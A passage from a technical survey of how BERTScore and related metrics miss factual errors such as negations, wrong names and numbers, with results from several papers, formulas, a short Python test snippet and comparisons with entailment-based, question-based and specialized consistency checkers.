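| Adjective | Swaps in another adjective | 67.0% | 84.0% |
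| Verb | Swaps in another verb | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Noun | Swaps in another noun | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Addition | Adds a noun, as in "dogs and cats" for "dogs" | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| Omission | Drops words at random | 96.5% | 99.0% |

BERTScore failed to prefer the correct summary in 85% of negation cases. It also did worse than guessing on names and numbers, which are among the details that readers of a news summary most need to be right. Summaries are longer than single sentences, which may have made the test harder. Omissions are probably easiest to detect because the program can remove several words, each of which lowers recall. A random noun or verb also tends to fit badly in the sentence, whereas a different name or number fits as well as the original.

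For the number items only, the correct candidate is the reference with its figures written out as words, so "$100 billion" becomes "one hundred billion dollars". The result for numbers therefore depends on how well BERTScore matches figures with words, and might be different for a full paraphrase.

#### How much the result depends on the test

The design of the items strongly affects the accuracy. Chen and Eger built two sets from PAWS, one with its original paraphrases and one with back-translations, which were closer to the references. Every metric was 2 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the original paraphrases. Accuracy averaged 28 points higher when a sentence contained both an added negation and a wrong number than when it contained only a wrong number. An accuracy of 65.3% therefore depends partly on these particular items and can't serve as an estimate of how often BERTScore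 makes the wrong choice in practice.

Chen and Eger also stood to benefit from a test suite on which existing metrics do badly, because they propose entailment-based scores that do much better on it. But Hanna and Bojar had no competing metric to promote, and BERTScore's accuracy on their edited references was even lower for most errors.

Some of the errors are also unrealistic. In one item, a program replaced the country Mali with "Melissa", a mistake few systems would make, and BLEURT still scored the result 0.834, higher than the 0.787 it gave a correct paraphrase. Chen and Eger expect more plausible errors, such as the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, to be even harder for metrics to catch.

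### How much of the score is word overlap

Near-copy tests use unusual pairs of sentences, so they don't show how much shared wording affects scores on ordinary text. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated this with a linear regression. They modelled each metric's score for a pair of texts as

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{meaning}+\beta\cdot\text{syntax}+\gamma\cdot\text{overlap}+\delta\cdot\text{word form}+\varepsilon$$

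"Meaning" is a human rating, "syntax" compares sentence structure, "overlap" is BLEU for single words, and "word form" compares features such as tense using static word vectors. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other four don't explain. Kaster and colleagues put all the variables on a common scale, so $\gamma$ is how many standard deviations the score rises when overlap rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

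On WMT translations from 2015 to 2017, the metrics' weight on overlap ranged from 0.24 to 0.64, and their weight on meaning ranged from 0.19 to 0.48. Overlap had the largest weight for BERTScore and MoverScore. If the weights were 0.6 for overlap and 0.3 for meaning, a translation one standard deviation above average in overlap, one below average in meaning, and average in everything else would score 0.3 standard deviations above average.

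The regression probably overstates the role of overlap. Individual human ratings are noisy, which lowers the estimated weight of meaning. Because good translations tend to share more words with the reference, the regression attributes some of the effect of meaning to overlap. The four factors explained only part of the variation in scores, with $R^2$ between 0.43 and 0.76 on the translations.

In a later near-copy test, Kaster and colleagues compared true paraphrases that shared few words with the original against false ones that shared many. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that the false ones tended to score higher. This test is harder than the one Zhang and colleagues ran on PAWS, where the true paraphrases also shared most of their words with the original.

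### How common near-copies are

These errors are fairly common. Chen and Eger found wrong pronouns, missing verbs and mistranslated names in the output of real translation systems. But for an error to cause the kind of wrong choice seen in these tests, the faulty text must also be closer to the reference's wording than the correct text is.

This is most likely when the reference and the candidate come from the same source. If the system that drafted one of WMT's 2026 references also competes, its uncorrected output is a near-copy of that reference, as in Hanna and Bojar's hard setting. The same problem arises in correcting medical notes or grammar if a system leaves the error in. It is also likely with reports written from a template, since two of them can differ only in "fracture" versus "no fracture".

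Near-copies should be rare in open-ended answers, where two people seldom choose the same words. A milder version of the problem can still affect a comparison of systems. A model trained on texts like the references learns their style, while a general-purpose model usually writes in its own. Suppose the trained model's style raises its average score by 0.01, and each text where it gets a number wrong scores 0.01 lower. If that happens in one text out of five, its average falls by only 0.002, so it still scores 0.008 higher than a general-purpose model that makes no such errors.

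Chen and Eger argue that their suite is relevant to real systems because metrics that rank higher on it also tend to rank higher on standard benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.37, or 0.60 without their own entailment-based metrics. The correlation is weak support, since a better language model could improve a metric's results on both even if near-copies never occurred in practice.

### Building a near-copy test

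Since accuracy depends so much on the items, the most useful test is one that uses the texts BERTScore will have to score. Hanna and Bojar's approach needs only two correct versions of each text and at least one incorrect version, and no human ratings or source texts. A test for a particular project could work as follows:

1. **Choose the references.** Pick about 200 for each type of error that matters, such as numbers in financial summaries or negations in drug advice. With 200 items, a measured accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 50 items, it is about 13.

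2. **Find a correct rewording of each reference.** The best source is real system output that a person has checked, because it differs from the reference as much as correct output normally does. A second human reference also works. Back-translation and paraphrasing models are quicker, but someone has to check that the meaning survived, and the results may stay too close to the reference.

3. **Put one error into a copy of each reference.** For negations, Anschütz and colleagues released their program as a Python package. Replace numbers with plausible ones and names with others of the same kind. Read every result and discard any that is still true.

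4. **Put the same error into the correct rewording.** This adds a minimal-change test on the same material. If BERTScore passes it and fails the near-copy test, the problem is that rewording costs too much compared with the error.

5. **Make a harmless change to another copy of the reference.** For "The company sold 40 trucks in March", this could be "The company sold 40 lorries in March". If it lowers the score as much as changing 40 to 70, BERTScore is reacting to the edit and not to the error.

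6. **Score everything with the settings planned for the real evaluation.** For English with the default settings, the near-copy test takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from bert_score import score

_, _, correct = score(rewordings, references, lang="en")
_, _, wrong = score(near_copies, references, lang="en")
print((correct > wrong).float().mean())
```

The three lists must be in the same order. The program prints the share of items on which the correct rewording scored higher, counting ties as failures. It helps to calculate this share separately for each type of error, because good results on omissions can hide bad ones on negations. It also helps to run any alternative metric on the same items, since an accuracy from someone else's test isn't comparable.

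An accuracy well below 50% means wording usually affects the score more than the error does. In that case, BERTScore shouldn't be used to choose between a system that follows the references' style and one that doesn't. If it still passes the minimal-change test, it can help compare two versions of one system that word their output in nearly the same way, provided the references weren't created from either version's output.

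## Factual errors in the output of real systems

Zhang and colleagues, who developed BERTScore, published the first list of factual errors that it misses. In an appendix to their paper, they ranked 560 German-to-English machine translations from most to least similar to their references, using human ratings, BERTScore and BLEU separately. They then picked out translations whose ranks differed sharply. The errors were made by real translation systems rather than planted by researchers.

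| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… lack of knowledge of the German language" | "… a lack of knowledge of English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "On Monday night Hungary closed …" | "Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed …" | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| "His car was still running in the driveway" | "His car was still in the driveway" | 299 | 49 | 71 |
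| "Currently the majority of staff are men" | "At the moment the men predominate among the staff" | 77 | 525 | 553 |
| "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play" | "In fact, several variables play a role" | 30 | 446 | 552 |
| "One was a man of about 5ft 11in tall" | "One of the men was about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |

The first sentence is about what keeps people out of the job market, and its translation names the wrong language. That translation ranked third from last by human ratings, but ahead of 429 others by BERTScore. The wrong day in the second row probably comes from the German phrase "in der Nacht zum Dienstag", which means the night before Tuesday, or Monday night. Real errors are often plausible, as these are, and leave the rest of the sentence intact.

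BERTScore makes the opposite mistake in the last three rows, where it ranks correct translations too low when they use different words. It ranks the sentence with the wrong language 315 places above the correct one about several variables. BLEU makes similar mistakes. Its ranking was closer to the human one for the sentence with the wrong language but further away for the one with the wrong day, and it ranked the first two paraphrases even lower than BERTScore did. These pairs can't show how common such mistakes are, because Zhang and colleagues chose them for their large disagreements in ranking.

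In one pair on the list, the negation moves but the meaning barely changes, so the pair isn't a clean example of a missed negation. In the reference, most Republicans "don't see Trump's temperament as a problem". In the translation, they "see Trump's temperament is not a problem". The pair ranked 34th by BERTScore, but it ranked 290th in the human ratings, probably because the translation is clumsy. If only the meaning matters, BERTScore's rank is more reasonable.

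### When the reference doesn't mention the fact

In the examples above, the reference includes the language, the day and the height, so BERTScore had the information it needed but gave it too little weight. But a summary or a long answer can also be wrong about something that isn't in the reference. The candidate then contradicts the source document but not the reference, so no metric could detect the error from the reference alone.

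An example article in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. Suppose the reference summary is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019". One system adds that the COVID-19 trials have started, and another adds that they haven't. Although only the first addition is true, both lower precision by about the same amount because the reference doesn't mention the trials.

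The obvious remedy is to compare the summary with the article. When Pagnoni and colleagues tested how well metrics track factual accuracy, they did this for BERTScore but compared summaries with the references for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. Any advantage BERTScore has over ROUGE in such a test could therefore come from using the article rather than from the contextual embeddings.

Their test set has 2,250 machine-written summaries of 500 news articles. Half of the articles come from CNN and the Daily Mail, and half from XSum, a collection with one-sentence summaries. Three people checked each summary sentence against the article and sorted any errors by type. By majority vote, 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained a factual error.

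This difference can make a metric look better than it is. XSum summaries reword the article more, so their BERTScore precision against the article is likely to be lower whether or not they are accurate. A score that only distinguished the two collections would have a correlation of about 0.51 with the presence of errors. Pagnoni and colleagues control for differences between the collections for this reason. A correlation with "factuality" reported in another paper may reflect the same kind of difference unless it also holds within a single collection.

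*TRUE* (2022) mostly avoids the problem by reporting each dataset separately, although one dataset, from Pagnoni and colleagues, still mixes the two collections. The study combines 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims checked against Wikipedia, in which people had judged whether each text was consistent with a source. In one example, the source gives the activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 92, and the summary gives it as 87. Every metric in the study uses the source as its reference, so BERTScore has no special advantage over BLEU. Each metric is scored by the area under the ROC curve for telling consistent texts from inconsistent ones, which is more useful for filtering out bad summaries than a correlation over whole systems.

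The researchers used BERTScore's precision, which did better than the alternatives in early experiments, with the recommended deberta-xlarge-mnli model. Precision makes sense when the reference is a whole article because it measures how well everything in the summary matches something in the article, whereas recall would penalize even a perfect summary for leaving most of the article out. Of the 12 metrics, those that use large entailment models or generate and answer questions about the text did significantly better than the others, including BERTScore.

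#### Why matching against the article can fail too

A longer text gives each wrong word more chances to find a good match. The Ebola article shows which errors this is likely to hide. The false sentences below are adapted from Pagnoni and colleagues' examples:

| Type of error | False sentence in the summary | Is the wrong detail in the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. | Yes, as the year of the outbreak |
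| Wrong subject | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. | Yes, in the part about trials |
| Wrong order of events | Scientists had to run trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. | Yes, with the steps the other way round |
| Wrong action | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. | No, but "approved" fits the same context |
| Invented detail | China has started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. | No |

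The first three sentences combine real details in the wrong way, so nearly every word has a counterpart in the article. Contextual embeddings should lower the similarity scores of those matches, since "2014" appears in a different context, but probably not by much. BERTScore should catch invented details more easily. Those were among the most common errors in the XSum summaries, while wrong subjects and unclear or wrong pronouns were the most common in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. How well BERTScore detects errors by comparing a summary with its article may therefore depend heavily on which errors a system tends to make.

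The 510-token limit can also make a true statement from the end of a long article look unsupported. Every approach in *TRUE* had trouble with long inputs. Comparing a summary with the article favours copying. A system that copies whole sentences gets nearly perfect precision and is usually accurate, but it may summarize poorly.

#### When the reference is wrong

Some references contain claims that the source doesn't support. *TRUE* includes a dataset, published by Maynez and colleagues in 2020, in which annotators checked the reference summary and four system summaries for each of 500 XSum articles. Only 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries, or about 255, contained nothing unsupported. Even if all 255 were references, the other 245 references, at least 49% of the total, would still contain something that isn't in the article.

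On XSum, a system can therefore lose recall by leaving out an unsupported claim in the reference and gain recall by guessing it. Some of these claims may be true, since a journalist can know more than the article contains, but they can't be confirmed from the article.

### Medical conclusions from falsified evidence

BERTScore also failed in a medical test, even though the references contained the facts at issue. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) collected 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They gave seven language models the abstracts of those earlier studies and asked each model to write the conclusion. They then repeated this after negating the factual claims in every abstract. The models wrote coherent but false conclusions from the altered abstracts instead of rejecting the false evidence.

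The published conclusion served as the reference. For comparison, a panel of three language models, one of which (o4-mini) was also among the seven tested, graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 with a detailed rubric:

| Model | BERTScore F1, true evidence | BERTScore F1, falsified evidence | Grade, true evidence | Grade, falsified evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
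| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek version | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

Five of the seven models got a higher BERTScore with falsified evidence than with true evidence, but the differences are no larger than the standard errors of about 0.01. Even averaged over all 81 topics, BERTScore therefore didn't distinguish false conclusions from true ones, whereas the language-model graders did.

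Negation is probably only part of the explanation. If these are raw scores from the default English model, the two Gemini scores would be about 0.14 and 0.08 after rescaling, not far above the average for random sentence pairs. Even the conclusions from true evidence would then differ so much from the references in wording that an error could lower the score only slightly further. BERTScore also failed to reflect improvements unrelated to negation. When Gemma received the true abstracts instead of relying on its memory, its grade rose from 1.77 to 2.58, but its BERTScore fell from 0.845 to 0.840.

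The graders' reliability is less certain than the size of the drop suggests. Ha and colleagues compared the graders with nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science and found correlations between 0.65 and 0.81. But those people rated conclusions from only two of the models, and none drawn from falsified evidence. Still, conclusions drawn from reversed findings are unlikely to be as good as the others in general, so the graders are very likely right that quality dropped.

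### Wrong matches between short phrases

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, asked seven AI systems to name research directions that were obscure between 2019 and 2023 but later became important. The reference list contains 66 such directions, and a prediction is correct only if it names the same direction as one of them. A wrong prediction here isn't a false statement, but BERTScore has a similar job, which is to tell the right answer from one that sounds like it. It got the order wrong in these two cases, with scores out of 100:

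| Reference | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| retrieval-augmented language models | Retrieval-augmented generation (89.6) | Program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning (89.8) |
| long-context understanding in large language models | Long-context dependence and context window limitations (90.1) | Interpretability and mechanistic understanding deficits (91.2) |

Zhou and colleagues point out that phrases from one field share a small vocabulary, and that RoBERTa-large gives technical terms similar vectors. Without rescaling, even unrelated phrases about machine learning score above 85. This explains why all the scores are high, but not why the wrong prediction scores higher than the correct one in the first row. The correct prediction repeats "retrieval-augmented" from the reference, while the wrong one shares no words with it. Capitalization may have contributed. If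 the software received the phrases as printed, it treated "Retrieval" and "retrieval" as different tokens, so the correct prediction lost an exact match on its most important word.

The paper lists four more references for which the prediction with the highest BERTScore was wrong, with scores from 86.7 to 89.3. These are weaker evidence because the system's list apparently held no correct answer for most of them, so a wrong one had to come first. The scores still show that a cutoff would be hard to set, since a wrong prediction can score 91.2 and a correct one 89.6.

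The effect on comparisons between systems is more serious. When the software compared each system's whole list with the reference list, all seven systems scored between 80.8 and 83.3. A system built on Qwen3-8B had the second-highest BERTScore but the lowest accuracy according to human annotators, who checked every prediction. The rank correlation between BERTScore and the human results is about zero. It rises to about 0.4 if BERTScore matches the predictions one by one, but with only seven systems, either figure could be due to chance.

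The reference list has gaps too. Zhou and colleagues took 100 predictions that matched nothing on the list and asked two people whether each was still a defensible answer. One accepted 57 and the other 49, so about half of these "errors" may be good answers missing from the list. Every score computed from the list has this problem, whichever metric is used.

### Marking answers right or wrong

Questions with short factual answers should be an easier case, because the reference is the fact itself. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, tested BERTScore as an automatic marker for such questions. They collected five systems' answers to 3,020 questions that people had typed into Google, and marked each answer by hand. They also used BERTScore to compare the question followed by the system's answer with the question followed by the reference answer, and counted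 a score of at least 0.5 as correct. The scores were presumably rescaled, since almost any two English texts would get a raw score above 0.5 from the default model.

The last column below follows from the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report:

| System | Average answer length, tokens | Answers that are correct | BERTScore's accuracy as a marker | Correct answers it accepted | Wrong answers it accepted |
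|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, which reads retrieved passages | 4.8 | 68.9% | 75.1% | 91.7% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.4 | 65.5% | 69.5% | 80.8% | 52% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 73.0% | 72.8% | 80.6% | 48% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 39.9 | 78.8% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 46% |
| Bing Chat | 49.7 | 79.9% | 67.5% | 70.2% | 43% |

A second human marker agreed with the first on 95.5% to 96.8% of the answers, while BERTScore was right on 67.5% to 76.0%. The third column shows how often a marker would be right if it accepted every answer without reading it. For Bing Chat this is 79.9%, compared with 67.5% for BERTScore. BERTScore also did worse than accepting everything for ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Averaged over the five systems, BERTScore was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.2% for accepting everything.

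It accepted about half of the wrong answers overall. The setup probably contributed to this. When both texts begin with the same question and the answer has only a few words, most of the tokens are identical whether or not the answer is right. A wrong answer is then a near-copy of the reference by construction, which fits the high acceptance rate for FiD's very short answers. (An appendix gives the formula without the question, so this explanation depends on the main text being accurate.)

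BERTScore can also reject correct answers when they are longer than the reference. "Leonardo da Vinci, a renowned Italian artist, painted the Mona Lisa" is correct, but the description of Leonardo has no match in the reference answer "Leonardo da Vinci". BERTScore rejected nearly 30% of Bing Chat's correct answers, compared with about 8% of FiD's.

A much simpler method did better. For the four chatbots and language models, it only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the system's answer, and for FiD it required an exact match. Across all five systems, it accepted about 80% of the correct answers, the same share as BERTScore, but only 4% of the wrong ones. It directly checks the words that decide whether an answer is right, while BERTScore averages their scores with those of all the other words.

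A different threshold might have helped. Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 because it seemed natural and didn't tune it. They examined 100 of BERTScore's mistakes for each system and attributed 15% to 33% of them to the threshold. But a higher threshold would also reject more correct answers, and a lower one would accept more wrong answers. Their results show that BERTScore judges answers poorly at 0.5, but don't show how well it would do at the best threshold.

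Some of the reference answers were also faulty. Wang and colleagues removed 590 of their 3,610 initial questions (16%) because the answer changes over time or the reference answer was badly flawed, but they kept questions whose reference answer was simply false. For "was star wars a book or a movie first?", the reference answer is "film", which they list as a factual error. Even a perfect metric should therefore mark a system wrong for answering "book".

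### Finding out which problem is more common

A low detection rate can come from the metric or from the references, and the remedy depends on which. One way to find out is to collect about 100 confirmed errors from the systems under evaluation, ideally by having someone check the outputs against the source. A second person then reads each false claim next to the reference alone and decides whether the reference contradicts it. Let $a$ be the share of errors that the reference contradicts, and $d$ the share of those that the metric detects. If the metric detects other errors only by chance, the share it catches for the right reason is

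$$\text{share caught}=a\cdot d$$

Suppose the references contradict 30 of the 100 errors and BERTScore detects half of those, or 15. Even a perfect reference-based metric would detect only 30, so replacing BERTScore would still leave 70 undetected. Comparing the output with the source, or writing references that cover the facts users care about, could help more. If the references contradicted 90 of the errors, BERTScore would detect 45 at the same rate, and a better metric could detect up to 90.

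Adding more references isn't a reliable way to raise $a$ with BERTScore, because the software keeps only the highest score. Suppose a summary says that a drug trial failed when it succeeded. One reference doesn't mention the trial, and a new one says that it succeeded. The new reference contradicts the summary but shares its words about the trial, so the summary may well score higher against it than against the first reference. Adding the new reference would then raise the false summary's score. One longer reference that covers all the important facts avoids this problem, although BERTScore may still give the contradiction too little weight.

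## Adding an entailment test or another check

Chen and Eger trace BERTScore's failures on negations, names and numbers to the fact that it measures similarity. They give the example of the reference "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine" and the candidate "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia". Each word in one has an identical or closely related word in the other, so the sentences are very similar even though they report different events. Better token matching wouldn't help, because even a perfect measure of similarity would give this pair a high score. Chen and Eger therefore call refinements such as Word Mover's Distance a "dead-end".

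They argue that a good candidate should be equivalent to its reference, meaning that each entails the other. Neither sentence about the soldiers entails the other. An NLI model estimates entailment directly.

### Turning three probabilities into a score

An NLI model takes an ordered pair of texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis ($e$), contradicts it ($c$) or does neither ($n$), which add up to 1. Chen and Eger tried five ways of combining these into one number: $e$, $-c$, $e-n$, $e-c$ and $e-n-2c$. They computed each with the reference as premise, with the candidate as premise, and as the average of the two.

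For translation, the plain probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, worked well:

$$N=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(e_{\text{reference}\to\text{candidate}}+e_{\text{candidate}\to\text{reference}}\big)$$

A translation should keep everything in the source and add nothing. Entailment from reference to candidate tests for additions, and entailment from candidate to reference tests for omissions. If the reference is "The patient took two tablets" and the candidate is "The patient took a tablet", the first probability might be 0.97 and the second 0.05, which average to a score of 0.51. An invented detail would lower the first probability instead, by about as much.

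The choice between $e$ and $-c$ also matters. Both statements about the soldiers could be true, so the pair is, strictly speaking, neutral, and $-c$, which penalizes only contradiction, might not penalize it.

An article should entail its summary, but the summary leaves things out and can't entail the whole article, so the test only makes sense with the article as premise. Chen and Eger got the best results with $-c$ in this setting. When they compared summaries with a reference summary instead, $e-c$ with the candidate as premise did best. That score is higher when the candidate covers the reference, but it ignores what the candidate adds. In the earlier Ebola example, the summary that falsely denies the start of the COVID-19 vaccine trials still entails the reference, so this score wouldn't penalize it.

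Chen and Eger chose these formulas partly using their evaluation data. When they instead chose the formula for each dataset using only the other datasets, the results fell by at most 1.9% for translation and 3.6% for summaries. Choosing formulas on the evaluation data therefore explains little of the advantage described below.

### What the entailment score gains and loses

Chen and Eger tested two existing NLI models, one based on RoBERTa and one on DeBERTa. The first two columns show accuracy on near-copy tests, in which a correct paraphrase has to outscore a copy of the reference with an error. The other two show Pearson correlations with human ratings of translations:

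| Score | Near-copies, all errors | Near-copies, meaning errors | Single translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 | 0.756 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 | 0.770 |

The entailment scores detect far more changes of meaning but match ratings of individual translations less closely. They are mostly near chance at detecting fluency errors such as misspellings, since a misspelled sentence usually still has the same meaning.

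Chen and Eger suggest that the low correlation is partly due to the training data, because NLI datasets contain many artificial sentences like "A girl is playing on a piano". Another likely reason is that entailment is close to all or nothing. An elegant translation and a clumsy one can both be equivalent to the reference, so both would score near 1, although raters would prefer the elegant one.

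For summaries, which score is better depends on the quality being measured. On SummEval, the two entailment scores had system-level Kendall correlations of 0.63 and 0.71 with ratings of consistency, compared with 0.22 for BERTScore. BERTScore did better on coherence, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.15 and 0.25 for the entailment scores.

### Averaging the two scores

Since each score is strong where the other is weak, Chen and Eger combined them in a weighted average:

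$$C=w\,N+(1-w)\,M$$

Here $N$ is the entailment score, $M$ is BERTScore or another standard metric, and $w$ is the weight on entailment. They first rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset. With $w=0.2$, BERTScore's correlation with ratings of single translations rose by about 4% and its accuracy on near-copies by about 24%. Judging by the before-and-after figures given for other metrics, these gains are relative to the original values, so the correlation would rise from 0.620 to about 0.645 and the accuracy from 65% to about 81%.

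The example about President Bush shows how the average works. BERTScore gave the correct paraphrase 0.980 and the copy that called him "she" 0.982. The RoBERTa entailment score was 0.951 for the paraphrase and 0.000 for the copy. Suppose that BERTScores in the dataset run from 0.90 to 1.00 and entailment scores from 0 to 1. The stretched BERTScores are then 0.80 and 0.82, and the combined scores are

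$$C_{\text{paraphrase}}=0.2(0.951)+0.8(0.80)=0.830,\qquad C_{\text{copy}}=0.2(0)+0.8(0.82)=0.656$$

The correct sentence now wins easily, but only because the two candidates had almost the same BERTScore. If one candidate has an entailment score of 1 and the other 0, the first wins unless its stretched BERTScore is lower by at least $w/(1-w)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.2. In the earlier invented example, "the drug is not safe" scored 0.924 against the reference "the drug is safe", and the correct paraphrase scored 0.80. If BERTScores ran from 0.80 to 1.00, the stretched gap would be 0.62, and the false sentence would still win. The correct paraphrase would need a weight above about 0.38 to win.

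Chen and Eger found that giving the entailment score a weight below 0.5 generally improved results on both kinds of test, and that weights of 0.2 to 0.3 gave the best balance for translation. For summaries, the best weight was 0.8, which improved the standard metrics by 25–30% on both kinds of test. With any weight above 0.5, a candidate with an entailment score of 1 always ranks above one with a score of 0, whatever their BERTScores.

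Stretching the scores can also change how the existing systems rank when someone adds a very bad one. If the new system lowers the minimum BERTScore from 0.90 to 0.80, the stretched BERTScore gaps between the other systems shrink by half, so entailment counts for more. Chen and Eger suggest taking the minimum and maximum from datasets already evaluated, and a paper should state the values it used.

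Averaging BERTScore with an entailment score is a suitable way to rank systems. It is less suitable for finding false statements, because a close match in wording can offset a contradiction. To find them, it is better to keep the two scores separate and list the candidates with low entailment scores.

### Checking a summary against its source

NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of sentences and can fail on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the article doesn't support. When a competitive NLI model was given both full texts, it assigned a probability of 0.91 to entailment.

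Their remedy is to pair every article sentence with every summary sentence. If $e_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i\,e_{ij}$$

In the example, the best support for the three summary sentences is 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would be 0.985.

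This is the formula for BERTScore's precision, with sentences in place of tokens and entailment in place of cosine similarity. It therefore has the same problem with averaging, though milder. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would score 0.89. The lowest sentence score is useful to report beside the average, and it also shows which sentence has the problem.

Laban and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. An NLI model applied to whole texts scored 61.3%, and the sentence-by-sentence method scored 72.1%. A trained version that uses all of each summary sentence's scores, instead of only the highest, scored 74.4%.

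Splitting texts into sentences can make an entailment test less accurate. Chen and Eger ran near-copy tests for summaries, comparing candidates with the article. The untrained sentence method was right 53% of the time, while the same NLI model was right 72% of the time on whole texts. A statement can also draw on two sentences of the article, neither of which entails it alone.

#### Asking questions about the summary

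Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a consistent summary and its source should lead to similar answers to the same questions. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared ways of carrying out each step. In their illustration, the source says that the Knicks beat the Rockets, and the summary says that the Knicks beat the Bucks:

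1. The software picks a noun phrase from the summary, "the Bucks".
2. One model writes a question that this phrase answers, "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. A second model answers the question from the source, "the Rockets".
4. A third model rates how well the two answers agree, here at 0.20.

The summary's score is the average of its question scores. The software drops questions that can't be answered from the summary, since these are probably badly written. It gives a question zero if the source contains no answer.

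On the SummaC datasets, with some labels corrected, the question-based method had a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 75.7% for the best entailment method. A version of BERTScore that compared each summary sentence with its three best matches in the article got 65.4%, although it used a model trained on inference. Combining the question-based and entailment methods raised accuracy to 79.5%, so the two catch partly different errors.

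Question answering has more steps that can go wrong than an entailment test. From the correct summary "The band will perform two shows", the software generated the question "Who will perform two shows?" The answering model wrongly marked the question as unanswerable from the article, which was about the band Twisted Sister, so the summary scored zero on that question. Question answering is also slower. In Laban and colleagues' timing on one graphics card, two earlier question-based methods processed 23 and 34 articles per minute, compared with about 430 for sentence-level entailment.

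A much faster method tests whether each name in the summary occurs in the source. Laban and colleagues' version could process 55,900 articles per minute, but its balanced accuracy was only 56.8%, since it can't detect when a name from the source appears in the wrong role. It can still supplement other checks. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026), a study of Indian court judgments, uses a name check and SummaC alongside review by a law expert.

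#### Specialized checkers

Newer checkers are models trained specifically to decide whether a document supports a claim. AlignScore, a small model based on RoBERTa, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. *MiniCheck* (2024) uses far fewer but harder examples. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences together, then wrote versions with one of the two missing. The model therefore had to learn to combine evidence and to detect when some of it was missing. The 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

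The compute used by each check matters because a single text can require many checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

These checkers' scores also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) appended empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries, which raised the scores from SummaC and several specialized checkers. The increase was often larger than the gain from switching to a more accurate summarizer. Adding a random sentence from the source to a false summary also raised most scores, often by at least as much as correcting the error. When a score averages over sentences, a true but irrelevant sentence partly offsets the false one. A developer who trains a summarizer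 to raise such a score could therefore end up with padded summaries. MiniCheck also lowered the scores of some harmless rewordings that contained a negation, such as "did not realize" for "mistakenly believed".

Entailment measures also do poorly on specialist text. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three of them with human ratings of 51 clinical-trial summaries. The best measure had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with overall faithfulness, and with so few summaries the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Correlations were weakest for unsupported claims, which can sound plausible but have no counterpart in the source.

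### Large language models as judges

An LLM judge can compare a text with its reference, its source or both. Many judges first split the text into claims. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the score of such a judge as

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, compared judges with specialized checkers on 12 sets of claims from summaries, answers and other texts. Each claim came with a document and a label for whether the document supported it. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims:

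| Checker | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
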